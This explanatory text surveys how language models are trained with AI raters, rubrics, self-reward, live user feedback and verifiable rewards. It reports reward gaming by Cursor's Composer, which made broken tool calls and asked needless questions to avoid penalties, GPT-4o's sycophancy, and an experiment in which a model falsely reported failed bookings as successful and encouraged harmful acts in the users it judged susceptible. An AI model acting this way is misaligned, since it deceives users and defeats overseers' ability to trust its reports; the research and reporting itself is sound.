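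The researchers tested this on several base models with the same set of prompts. GPT-4's feedback raised most models' win rates by more than ten percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, without any feedback, did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the fine-tuning answers and gave the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. They found the same pattern with Claude in place of GPT-4.

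Their explanation is that feedback can only promote answers that the student model already writes. They illustrated this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Feedback moved the student towards the best of its own answers, which were still worse than those it could have learned by imitating the teacher. Imitation can also be cheaper, because a model has to read both answers to compare them, but only the question to write one.

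In the experiment, GPT-4 wrote the answers, gave the feedback and then judged the finished models, and Claude did all three in the repeat. Sharma and colleagues matched the rater and the final judge on purpose, to give feedback its best chance. But if GPT-4 prefers its own style, it will also favor models that imitate it, and the experiment cannot separate this preference from real quality.

Even if the result holds, it matters mainly to developers who have a stronger model to copy. The makers of the strongest models don't have one, so for them the value of AI raters depends on whether a model can recognise a better answer than it usually writes. Lee and colleagues got a gain when a model judged answers from an identical copy of itself, which copying a stronger model cannot explain.

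### When judging is easier than writing

Suppose a policy writes a good answer with probability $c$, and a rater who sees one good answer and one bad one picks the good one with probability $q$. If the policy writes two answers and the rater chooses, the result is good with probability $c^2 + 2c(1-c)\,q$. The improvement over a single answer is

$$c\,(1-c)\,(2q-1)$$

If $q$ is 0.5, the rater is guessing and the improvement is zero. This is the extreme case of the main objection to AI raters, that a rater cannot reward what it cannot recognise. The improvement is also zero if $c$ is 0, because the policy never writes a correct answer. With $q = 0.78$, the improvement is 14 percentage points for a policy that is right half the time, but less than 3 points for one that is right 5 percent of the time. Training can repeat the process many times, so the final gain may be larger, but the policy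 must produce some good answers at the start.

The usual reply to the objection is that judging is easier than writing. A reader can enjoy a good novel without being able to write one. With the leases, whether judging is easier depends on the question. Finding the notice clause may mean reading forty pages, while checking an answer that cites clause 14 takes a minute. But checking that no later amendment changes clause 14 takes about as much reading as finding that out in the first place.

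Language models may not share the human advantage in judging answers. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that models are often better at writing answers than at telling good ones from bad.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can pick out the best of its own short stories. A Qwen3 model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and selected the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2, the outside judge, preferred the selected story to an unselected one more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The selected story's win rate rose with the number of stories and was higher for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one. These models could therefore recognise better fiction than they typically produced. But the judge was also an AI, and any bias it shares with the Qwen3 models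 would also raise the win rate.

Larger models are also better raters. Agreement with human choices on summaries rose from 62.7 percent for the smallest PaLM 2 to 73.8 percent for the middle one and 78.0 percent for the largest. AI feedback should therefore become more useful as models improve, as long as the answers don't become harder to judge at the same rate.

A model can also help a human rater without replacing one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people evaluated summaries significantly better when a model pointed out possible flaws. A lawyer could similarly use a model that lists every amendment missing from an answer.

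### Raters that reason and rubrics

Since the early experiments, developers have changed what they ask of AI raters. One simple change is to have the rater reason before it chooses. In tests by Lee and colleagues, this raised the rater's agreement with people about summaries by about a percentage point. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) has the rater answer the question itself, criticise the other answers in light of its own, and then pick one. This way, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters gave good feedback from a principle as vague as "best for humanity". On a question about a lease, however, a rater that starts with the wrong notice period would mark down every answer that got it right.

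A rubric gives the rater a checklist for the particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. They give essential points a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and 0.9 for avoiding a likely mistake. For the Leeds warehouse, the essential point would be the six-month notice period. Citing clause 14 would be important, giving the last day for the letter optional, and the mistake to avoid would be mentioning an amendment that does not exist. An answer with the right period and no invented amendment, but without the clause or the date, scores $1.9/2.9$, or about 0.66.

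A rater with this checklist doesn't need to know the notice period, since it only has to look for "six months" in the answer. That resolves part of the objection, but someone who knows the lease has to write the rubric.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which scores answers against rubrics written by physicians. In the versions below that use a rubric, the rater read all the criteria and then gave one overall score.

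| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI rater, score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| AI rater, score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI rater with a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI rater with a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| AI rater with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

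Adding a reference answer to plain scoring gained about eight points, as did adding a rubric, and adding both gained twelve. The best result is still 64 points short of a perfect score, compared with 76 for plain scoring, so it is only 16 percent closer. Some of the gain may again come from a stronger model, since OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the rubrics. HealthBench also suits a method that trains on rubrics, but the method improved scores on multiple-choice science questions too, by up to 7 percent relative to plain scoring.

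Rubrics helped weak raters most. When Gunjal and colleagues used a rater with only 7 billion parameters, the policy trained with rubrics performed nearly as well as policies trained with larger raters. Generic criteria such as "the response is concise" worked worse than criteria written for each question.

Rubrics can also work alongside automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which a mixture of the two worked better than either one alone.

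### Rubrics that change during training

A model can overoptimise a fixed rubric just as it can any other reward. Motwani and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write fiction, with a fixed rubric as the reward. The reward rose steadily, but the stories soon stopped improving. When they trained on a single criterion, such as a coherent plot, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

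They therefore began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion always got half the weight, and the older ones shared the rest. The rater was a frozen copy of the starting model. For each criterion, it compared in pairs the eight stories the policy had written for a prompt, and a story's reward was its share of wins.

With this method the model was still improving after 1,000 steps. The training used no human feedback or stronger model. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and they preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5 percent of the time. On FictionBench, a test in which GPT-5.2 compares stories, the trained model won 73.9 percent of the time, against 57.5 percent for training with the fixed rubric. Most of that difference came from comparing stories instead of scoring them one by one, since pairwise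 comparison with a fixed rubric reached 69.6 percent.

The 4-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion one in 12 percent of comparisons before training and 40 percent after. It still lost more often than it won, so by this measure the training improved it less than doubling its size would have. Larger models gained more from the same method. The win rate over the starting model was 54.6 percent with 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2 percent with 14 billion.

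The choice of judge mattered here too. On another writing test, GPT-5.2 chose the trained model 69 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 59 percent. When Claude scored the stories against a rubric instead, the trained model did slightly worse than the original.

### Models that reward themselves repeatedly

If training a model on its own ratings makes it better at rating as well as writing, each round could make the next more effective. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta tested this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024).

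The model was first fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. In each later round, it wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each one three times, on a scale of up to five points. It then trained on pairs of the best and worst answers to each prompt, using direct preference optimisation.

| Round | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings when judging | Average length of answers |
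|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fine-tuning only) | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model became a slightly better rater, although it saw no new examples of judging. Over the two rounds of self-reward, its odds of beating GPT-4 Turbo rose 2.3-fold. But GPT-4 was the judge, and the answers grew to 2.3 times their original length, so part of the rise may be due to length. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred answers from the later rounds.

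The model hardly improved at mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped it make better use of what it had already learned, which would make the improvement another case of elicitation. They stopped after the third round and expected the effect to level off eventually.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeats the method with a different starting model, a control for length and one more round of training. The win rate rose from 26.9 percent in the first round to 30.4 and 34.9 in the next two, but only to 35.5 in the fourth. A version in which the model also judged its own judgements and trained on the better ones reached 39.4 percent in the fourth round. It was still improving, but had gained less than 12 percentage points over the four rounds.

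A simplified version of self-reward shows why the gains run out. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a model whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives to that answer:

$$r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

With this reward in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose a model gives the right notice period 60 percent of the time and one particular wrong period 40 percent of the time. After one round it is right 69 percent of the time, after two rounds 84 percent and after three 96 percent. If it starts out right only 40 percent of the time, the same three rounds reduce that to 4 percent. The model becomes more consistent without learning anything about the lease. This can still be useful, and the paper cites experiments on reasoning in which such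 a reward beat trained reward models, but the gains stop once the model gives the same answer every time.

Long training can also undo its own gains. In a common form of self-reward, the model answers a question many times and is rewarded for giving the most frequent answer. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment in which this method improved the model at first, but its performance then suddenly collapsed. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes reports of models that learned to ignore the question and always give the same answer. A model that answers "ninety days" to every question about a lease gets the full reward each time because its answers always match.

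Better judgement alone may not prevent this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes experiments by Lin in which a model was trained on programming problems, with every answer checked automatically. Its success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, and a KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

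## Feedback from live users

A model that trains on its own ratings eventually has nothing new to learn from them. Live users bring new problems every day and react to each answer, and many companies hope to use this data to improve their models repeatedly. They release a model and record whether users accept, edit, rate or abandon its answers. A program turns those actions into rewards for training a new model, whose users supply the data for the next round. If a better model also attracts more users, each round has more data than the last, and the gains could compound.

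### What users' actions measure

| Signal | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion | Whether it looked useful at the time | Mistakes the user notices later or never |
| Keeping the accepted text | Whether it survived further work | Faults nobody has found yet |
| Editing the answer | What the user wanted instead | Which edits are corrections and which are new work |
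| Thumbs up or a heart | Whether the user liked the answer | Whether it was true, and what silent users thought |
| A complaint or a rephrased request | Whether the answer fell short | Whether the model or the request was at fault |
| Continuing, or returning the next day | Whether people want to use the product | Whether it helped them |
| Leaving | Very little | Whether the user had finished or given up |

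Suppose an employee asks a chatbot for the notice period on the Leeds warehouse lease, reads "ninety days" and closes the chat. The log would look the same if the chatbot had correctly answered "six months". The company discovers the mistake when the landlord rejects the notice, and by then nobody connects it with the chatbot.

Most users give no explicit reaction. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that the resulting data contain no definite negatives, since silence may mean dislike or indifference. The data also have selection bias, because the people who react may differ from those who don't.

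Written complaints contain more information than clicks, but they are hard to use. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) annotated 109 conversations. In the later turns, more than half of the users' messages commented on the model's previous answer, and few of these comments were positive. GPT-4o-mini found only 36 percent of the comments, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained none. Some of the praise was for answering requests that the model should have refused.

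Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about. They gave a reward model the complaint and both answers. It scored the new answer higher than the original 81 percent of the time when the stronger model had not been given the complaint, and 89 percent when it had. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a stronger model. Training on answers that took the complaints into account helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

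### Why old data goes stale

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the direction of each update is

$$\text{average over answers } a \text{ from } \pi \text{ of } R(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $s$ is the situation, such as the code around a programmer's cursor, $\pi$ is the policy and $R$ is the reward. The gradient $\nabla\log\pi$ is the change in the weights that would make answer $a$ more likely. The formula holds only if the answers come from the policy in training. After an update, the logs describe an older model, which made different suggestions and different mistakes.

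Reward models also lose accuracy on newer data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on comparisons up to a September 2024 batch predicted 72.5 percent of the annotators' choices in that batch, but only 57.2 percent in a batch from the following month. When the annotators chatted with the characters themselves, accuracy fell from 60.8 to 50.3 percent, about the level of chance.

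The researchers also trained two copies of a model, one on conversations with the latest version and one on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different models, people given the copy trained on the fresher conversations used it 10.6 percent more than people given the other copy.

### Cursor's two loops

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, aims to make developers "an order of magnitude more productive", or ten times as productive. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025 the company said it trains Tab on whether users accept its suggestions.

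Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gains from showing a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25 percent. It has to learn when to show nothing as well as what to suggest. Cursor releases a new version and collects data from it within two hours, so each training step uses fresh data.

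The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests, with fewer interruptions. Cursor does not give the original acceptance rate, but if it was 30 percent, the number of rejected suggestions fell by about 30 percent. This makes the editor less annoying, but far from ten times as productive for its users.

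In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Developers usually train such models in simulated environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They collect billions of tokens from real sessions, convert users' reactions into rewards, update the weights and check the result on a set of tests. A round takes about five hours. These are the A/B results for Composer 1.5:

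| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Composer also learned to exploit its reward. The system originally discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail and so avoid the negative reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was never penalised for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

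Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users want their work done. Their examples only partly support this. Engineers caught the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and editing would have fallen steeply if they had not changed the reward.

All of these figures are Cursor's own, and there seems to be no independent test of either loop. Outside rankings measure the finished product. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on an index of coding agents, at a fraction of its rivals' prices. But the model builds on Kimi K2.5, a free model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so its rank is weak evidence of what live feedback contributed. RLinf, an open-source project, has rebuilt the Tab method. In its version, described in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*,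 a suggestion counts as rejected if the user hasn't accepted it within ten seconds, so the model is also trained to avoid suggestions that the user was still considering.

### Gains in other products

A user's corrections can show the model what it should have written. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent this way. The system records the text before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer moves on, and treats whatever is now between those two passages as the right answer. Another model then trims that answer to the part that was needed at the time.

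The acceptance rate rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent, a factor of 1.4 and the largest rise among the coding tools described here, though rejections fell by only 13 percent. The model also did better with programmers outside the company, and Dong and colleagues report that more data kept helping. However, they kept the training answers short enough to check in seconds. Shorter suggestions may be easier to accept, so some of the gain could come from length.

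GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12 percent higher acceptance rate for the company's Copilot tool. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month, changing the data, the training method and sometimes the base model, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback.

Conversation gives a less reliable signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predicted and actual changes in the rate of hearts had a correlation of 0.95. The researchers then gave this reward different weights in training, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety:

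| Weight of the heart reward | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28 percent increase means 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Users often send a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model trained with the highest weight therefore began saying goodbye to users who had not finished talking. Both trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Here too, the reward model predicted preferences well but was a poor target for training.

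Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, ended up using such signals only to help select examples for fine-tuning. They found that users rarely gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, and often gave one to flattering farewells. For reinforcement learning, they relied on trained annotators' choices.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also used more recent data and changed the chatbot's memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept the model from being too agreeable.

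Users soon complained that ChatGPT flattered them absurdly. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. It also encouraged users' anger, doubts and impulsive plans, which OpenAI recognised as a risk to their mental health.

Before release, the company's offline tests covered subjects such as mathematics, programming and general chat, and the results were good, but none of the tests it required for release measured sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the A/B tests, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users preferred this version to the other candidates and were more likely to come back to it every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the model felt off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results.

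The A/B test could not have revealed the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users like flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the more flattering model then scores better on a test of what users like. The testers who objected judged the answers by a different standard.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. That version also had problems. Altman admitted that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't explain most of them.

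OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B results were good. It did not promise to stop using ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

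GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, was less validating, and outside researchers found it safer in conversations about mental health, but some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A company with a goal like this has an incentive to release the model that users return to most.

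### Models that single out susceptible users

An average rating can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on conversations that another model had rated as a user might. Their training method needs only good and bad labels, not pairs of answers.

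In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and gave bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another task, the model advised people tempted by drugs, violence or theft, some of whom rated it highly when it encouraged them.

The most important result came when only 2 percent of these users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards this behaviour because treating the two groups differently earns the highest average reward. After this training, the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before.

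The researchers tried to prevent the harm by adding safety data, up to 75 percent of the training set, but this had little effect. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

These experiments show what training on such ratings can produce, but not how often real users give them. Williams and colleagues described many of the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify, though the result also held without this hint. They did not test real people or models larger than 27 billion parameters. Still, even a small percentage of susceptible users can be a large number of people. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users, about 560,000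 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The same incentive could affect the lease chatbot. An employee who wants to leave the Leeds warehouse this summer may rate the answer "ninety days" higher than "six months". A model trained on such ratings could learn to tell impatient employees what they hope to hear.

### Whether the gains compound

If each round multiplies a measure by $1+g$, a tenfold gain takes

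$$n = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln(1+g)}$$

rounds. A gain of 2.28 percent, the increase in lasting edits for Composer 1.5, would have to be repeated 102 times. With a round every five hours, that would take only three weeks if every round gave as much. Cursor does not say how many rounds produced the 2.28 percent, so its figures can't show whether later rounds gave less than earlier ones.

Meta's results give a better view of successive rounds. Nie and colleagues compared each of the eight versions released after the public launch with its predecessor in a week-long A/B test. They measured breadth, which is how regularly people used the characters, and depth, which is how much they used them when they did. Seven of the eight versions improved on both. These are three of the later results:

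| Version | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

The gains showed no steady rise or decline across rounds. Version 12 had overoptimised its reward. The reward model for user conversations scored that version's answers higher 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual range, but use stagnated. Afterwards the team deliberately took smaller steps, aiming for about 60 percent.

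Even if all eight versions had matched the best result for each measure, breadth would have doubled and depth would have risen about fourfold. The real totals must be lower, and some of the improvement came from new features. For example, letting the characters create images on request raised breadth by 1.7 percent. More use of a chatbot is also a doubtful measure of quality, as the GPT-4o update showed. Before the public launch, seven rounds of training for engaging conversation had left the model worse at mathematics than the ordinary Llama model. It scored 50.5 percent on a competition test, compared with 68.0 percent for Llama.

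One improvement at Meta did exceed a factor of ten. The characters often answered in English when people wrote to them in Hindi. The team collected examples of this failure from live conversations, trained on corrected versions and adjusted the reward model, which had favoured English. On a difficult set of test cases, the failure rate fell from 75 to 1.5 percent, a factor of 50. Live use helped by exposing a specific fault that the developers could fix. A company can make this kind of gain only once for each fault, much as with teaching GPT-3 to answer requests.

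Acceptance rates also can't exceed 100 percent, so Tencent's 25.7 percent could never rise tenfold. Cutting rejections to a tenth would require an acceptance rate of about 93 percent. Cursor's engineers note that even a perfect model sometimes couldn't know what a programmer will do next.

A continuously running loop might still do better than these experiments. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements from training on a fixed set of user conversations. It also predicts major gains from a model that keeps learning after release, but does not test this. So far, no public results show a loop making a model ten times better overall.

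Most companies get too little feedback to run such a loop. Meta trained its reward model for hearts on about 100,000 of them. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting that many takes 100 million messages. If the company with the leases gets 10,000 questions a year, it can expect about ten hearts. It would learn more by asking a lawyer to check a few hundred of the answers.

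## When an automatic check replaces the rater

For some questions, the company with the leases could train a model without having anyone judge its answers. Suppose a lease can end on 25 March 2028 with six months' notice, so the letter must go out by 25 September 2027. A program can generate thousands of such leases, calculate each deadline and score the model's answer against it. A longer or more flattering answer doesn't score higher. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward. The largest gains from feedback since late 2024 have come in mathematics and programming, where a known answer or a test can determine the reward.

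### Why mathematics and code came first

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model with 671 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, without first fine-tuning it on human examples. The training problems came from mathematics, programming and logic. A program scored each mathematical answer by comparing it with the known one, and scored code by running it on test cases. A second, equally weighted reward depended on whether the model had marked off its reasoning from its answer.

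On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's share of correct answers rose fivefold, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its errors fell by a factor of 3.8. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the share to 86.7 percent and reduced errors by a factor of 6.3 from the original level. The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it learned to recheck its work and try other approaches.

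Training took 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or more than 5 million answers in total. Human raters could hardly have judged that many. A learned reward model could have, but DeepSeek avoided one for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models in large training runs. An exact check of a final answer doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes.

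Writing good checks still takes work. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites that don't publish their test cases, and had an older model write programs to generate test cases for them. DeepSeek threw out tests that rejected solutions known to be correct, then kept only the remaining tests that caught solutions known to be wrong.

### One training step with eight answers

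DeepSeek trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO removes PPO's critic, which is usually about as large as the policy. It samples several answers to the same question from the policy and uses their average reward as the estimate of an answer's expected reward.

Suppose the model answers the question about the lease eight times and gives the right date twice. The rewards are two ones and six zeros. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The advantage of answer $i$ is

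$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages add up to zero. The training program then makes every token in the two correct answers more likely and every token in the other six less likely, with the same clipping as in PPO. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training rewards faulty reasoning that reaches the correct date and penalizes sound reasoning that has a slip in the last line.

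The advantages depend on how many of the eight answers are correct:

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias, because groups whose rewards hardly vary get larger advantages. A single success among eight counts for a lot. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. With $G$ answers and a chance $p$ of getting each one right, the probability that a group contains both kinds is

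$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model generates 16 answers, the chance that at least one is correct is 15 percent for a problem it solves one time in a hundred, and 1.6 percent for a problem it solves one time in a thousand.

GRPO also includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, but DeepSeek set its strength $\beta$ to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The policy could therefore move much further from the base model than in ordinary RLHF.

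### The ceiling and the speed of approach

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured what more of this training brings. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by one processor, and their longest run took 100,000. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and tested the model on those every 100 steps, with 16 answers per problem. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

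$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and $R_0$ is the score at the start. $A$ is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited compute, given the same starting model, data and method. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A method with a larger $B$ or a smaller $C_{\text{mid}}$ is more efficient because it gets near its ceiling with less compute.

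If $B$ is 2, the model makes 10 percent of its total gain by a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 90 percent by three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99 percent by ten times. Multiplying the budget by ten from three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ adds less than a tenth of the total gain, so any large improvement beyond that point requires a higher ceiling.

Calculating the model's last layer at higher precision gave the largest reported gain, raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which means 19 percent fewer wrong answers. Precision matters because one program generates the answers and another trains the model, and rounding makes them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. GRPO divides one probability by the other, so small mismatches distort the updates. A different loss function, larger batches and a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 also raised the ceiling. A larger model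 overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's score using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages, mostly affected efficiency or made little difference. The improvements also overlapped. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then removed them one at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling. Higher precision had helped a lot in the earlier method, but returning to lower precision in the combined method made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

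Scores from early in a training run can predict later scores. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched the score at 100,000, but the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used a wider range of tests. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training and continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The predictions were reliable for mathematics and the average score, but less so for programming and planning.

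They also found that a straight line on a logarithmic scale often fitted the early steps as well as the S-curve did. One of their models kept following the line, while the other levelled off. A developer may therefore see steady early gains without knowing where the ceiling is.

### A better base model learns more

The law by Khatri and colleagues holds the starting model fixed. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used chess because small models can learn the game and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on lines of possible moves, and then applied GRPO to chess puzzles. The model got a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

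The loss after pretraining closely predicted the score after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of −0.93 at the lowest level of reinforcement learning compute tested and −0.99 at the highest. Models pretrained on more text also improved faster. Their gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Fourteen versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

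The best division of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning shifted as the budget grew. For a model with 20 million parameters, the share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent. Starting reinforcement learning too early, from a weak base model, brought little improvement. These models are tiny by current standards, but the result suggests that developers who cut back on pretraining also gain less from feedback. That makes it hard to treat feedback as a substitute for pretraining, as some in the industry did in 2023.

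### Ord's comparison with thinking for longer

Epoch AI's central estimate was that training a model to reason gave a compute-equivalent gain of about ten. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an example in which $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training achieve the performance that used to take $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Reaching that performance costs about a tenth as much, though the estimate is rough.

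The gain took little extra compute because post-training had been such a small share of the total. In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked what would happen once that share was no longer small. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares spending compute on more reinforcement learning for a reasoning model with spending it on more reasoning tokens for each question, called inference compute.

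The evidence comes mainly from charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models o1 and o3. The last column extends each reading at a constant rate per tenfold increase in compute:

| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME score | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
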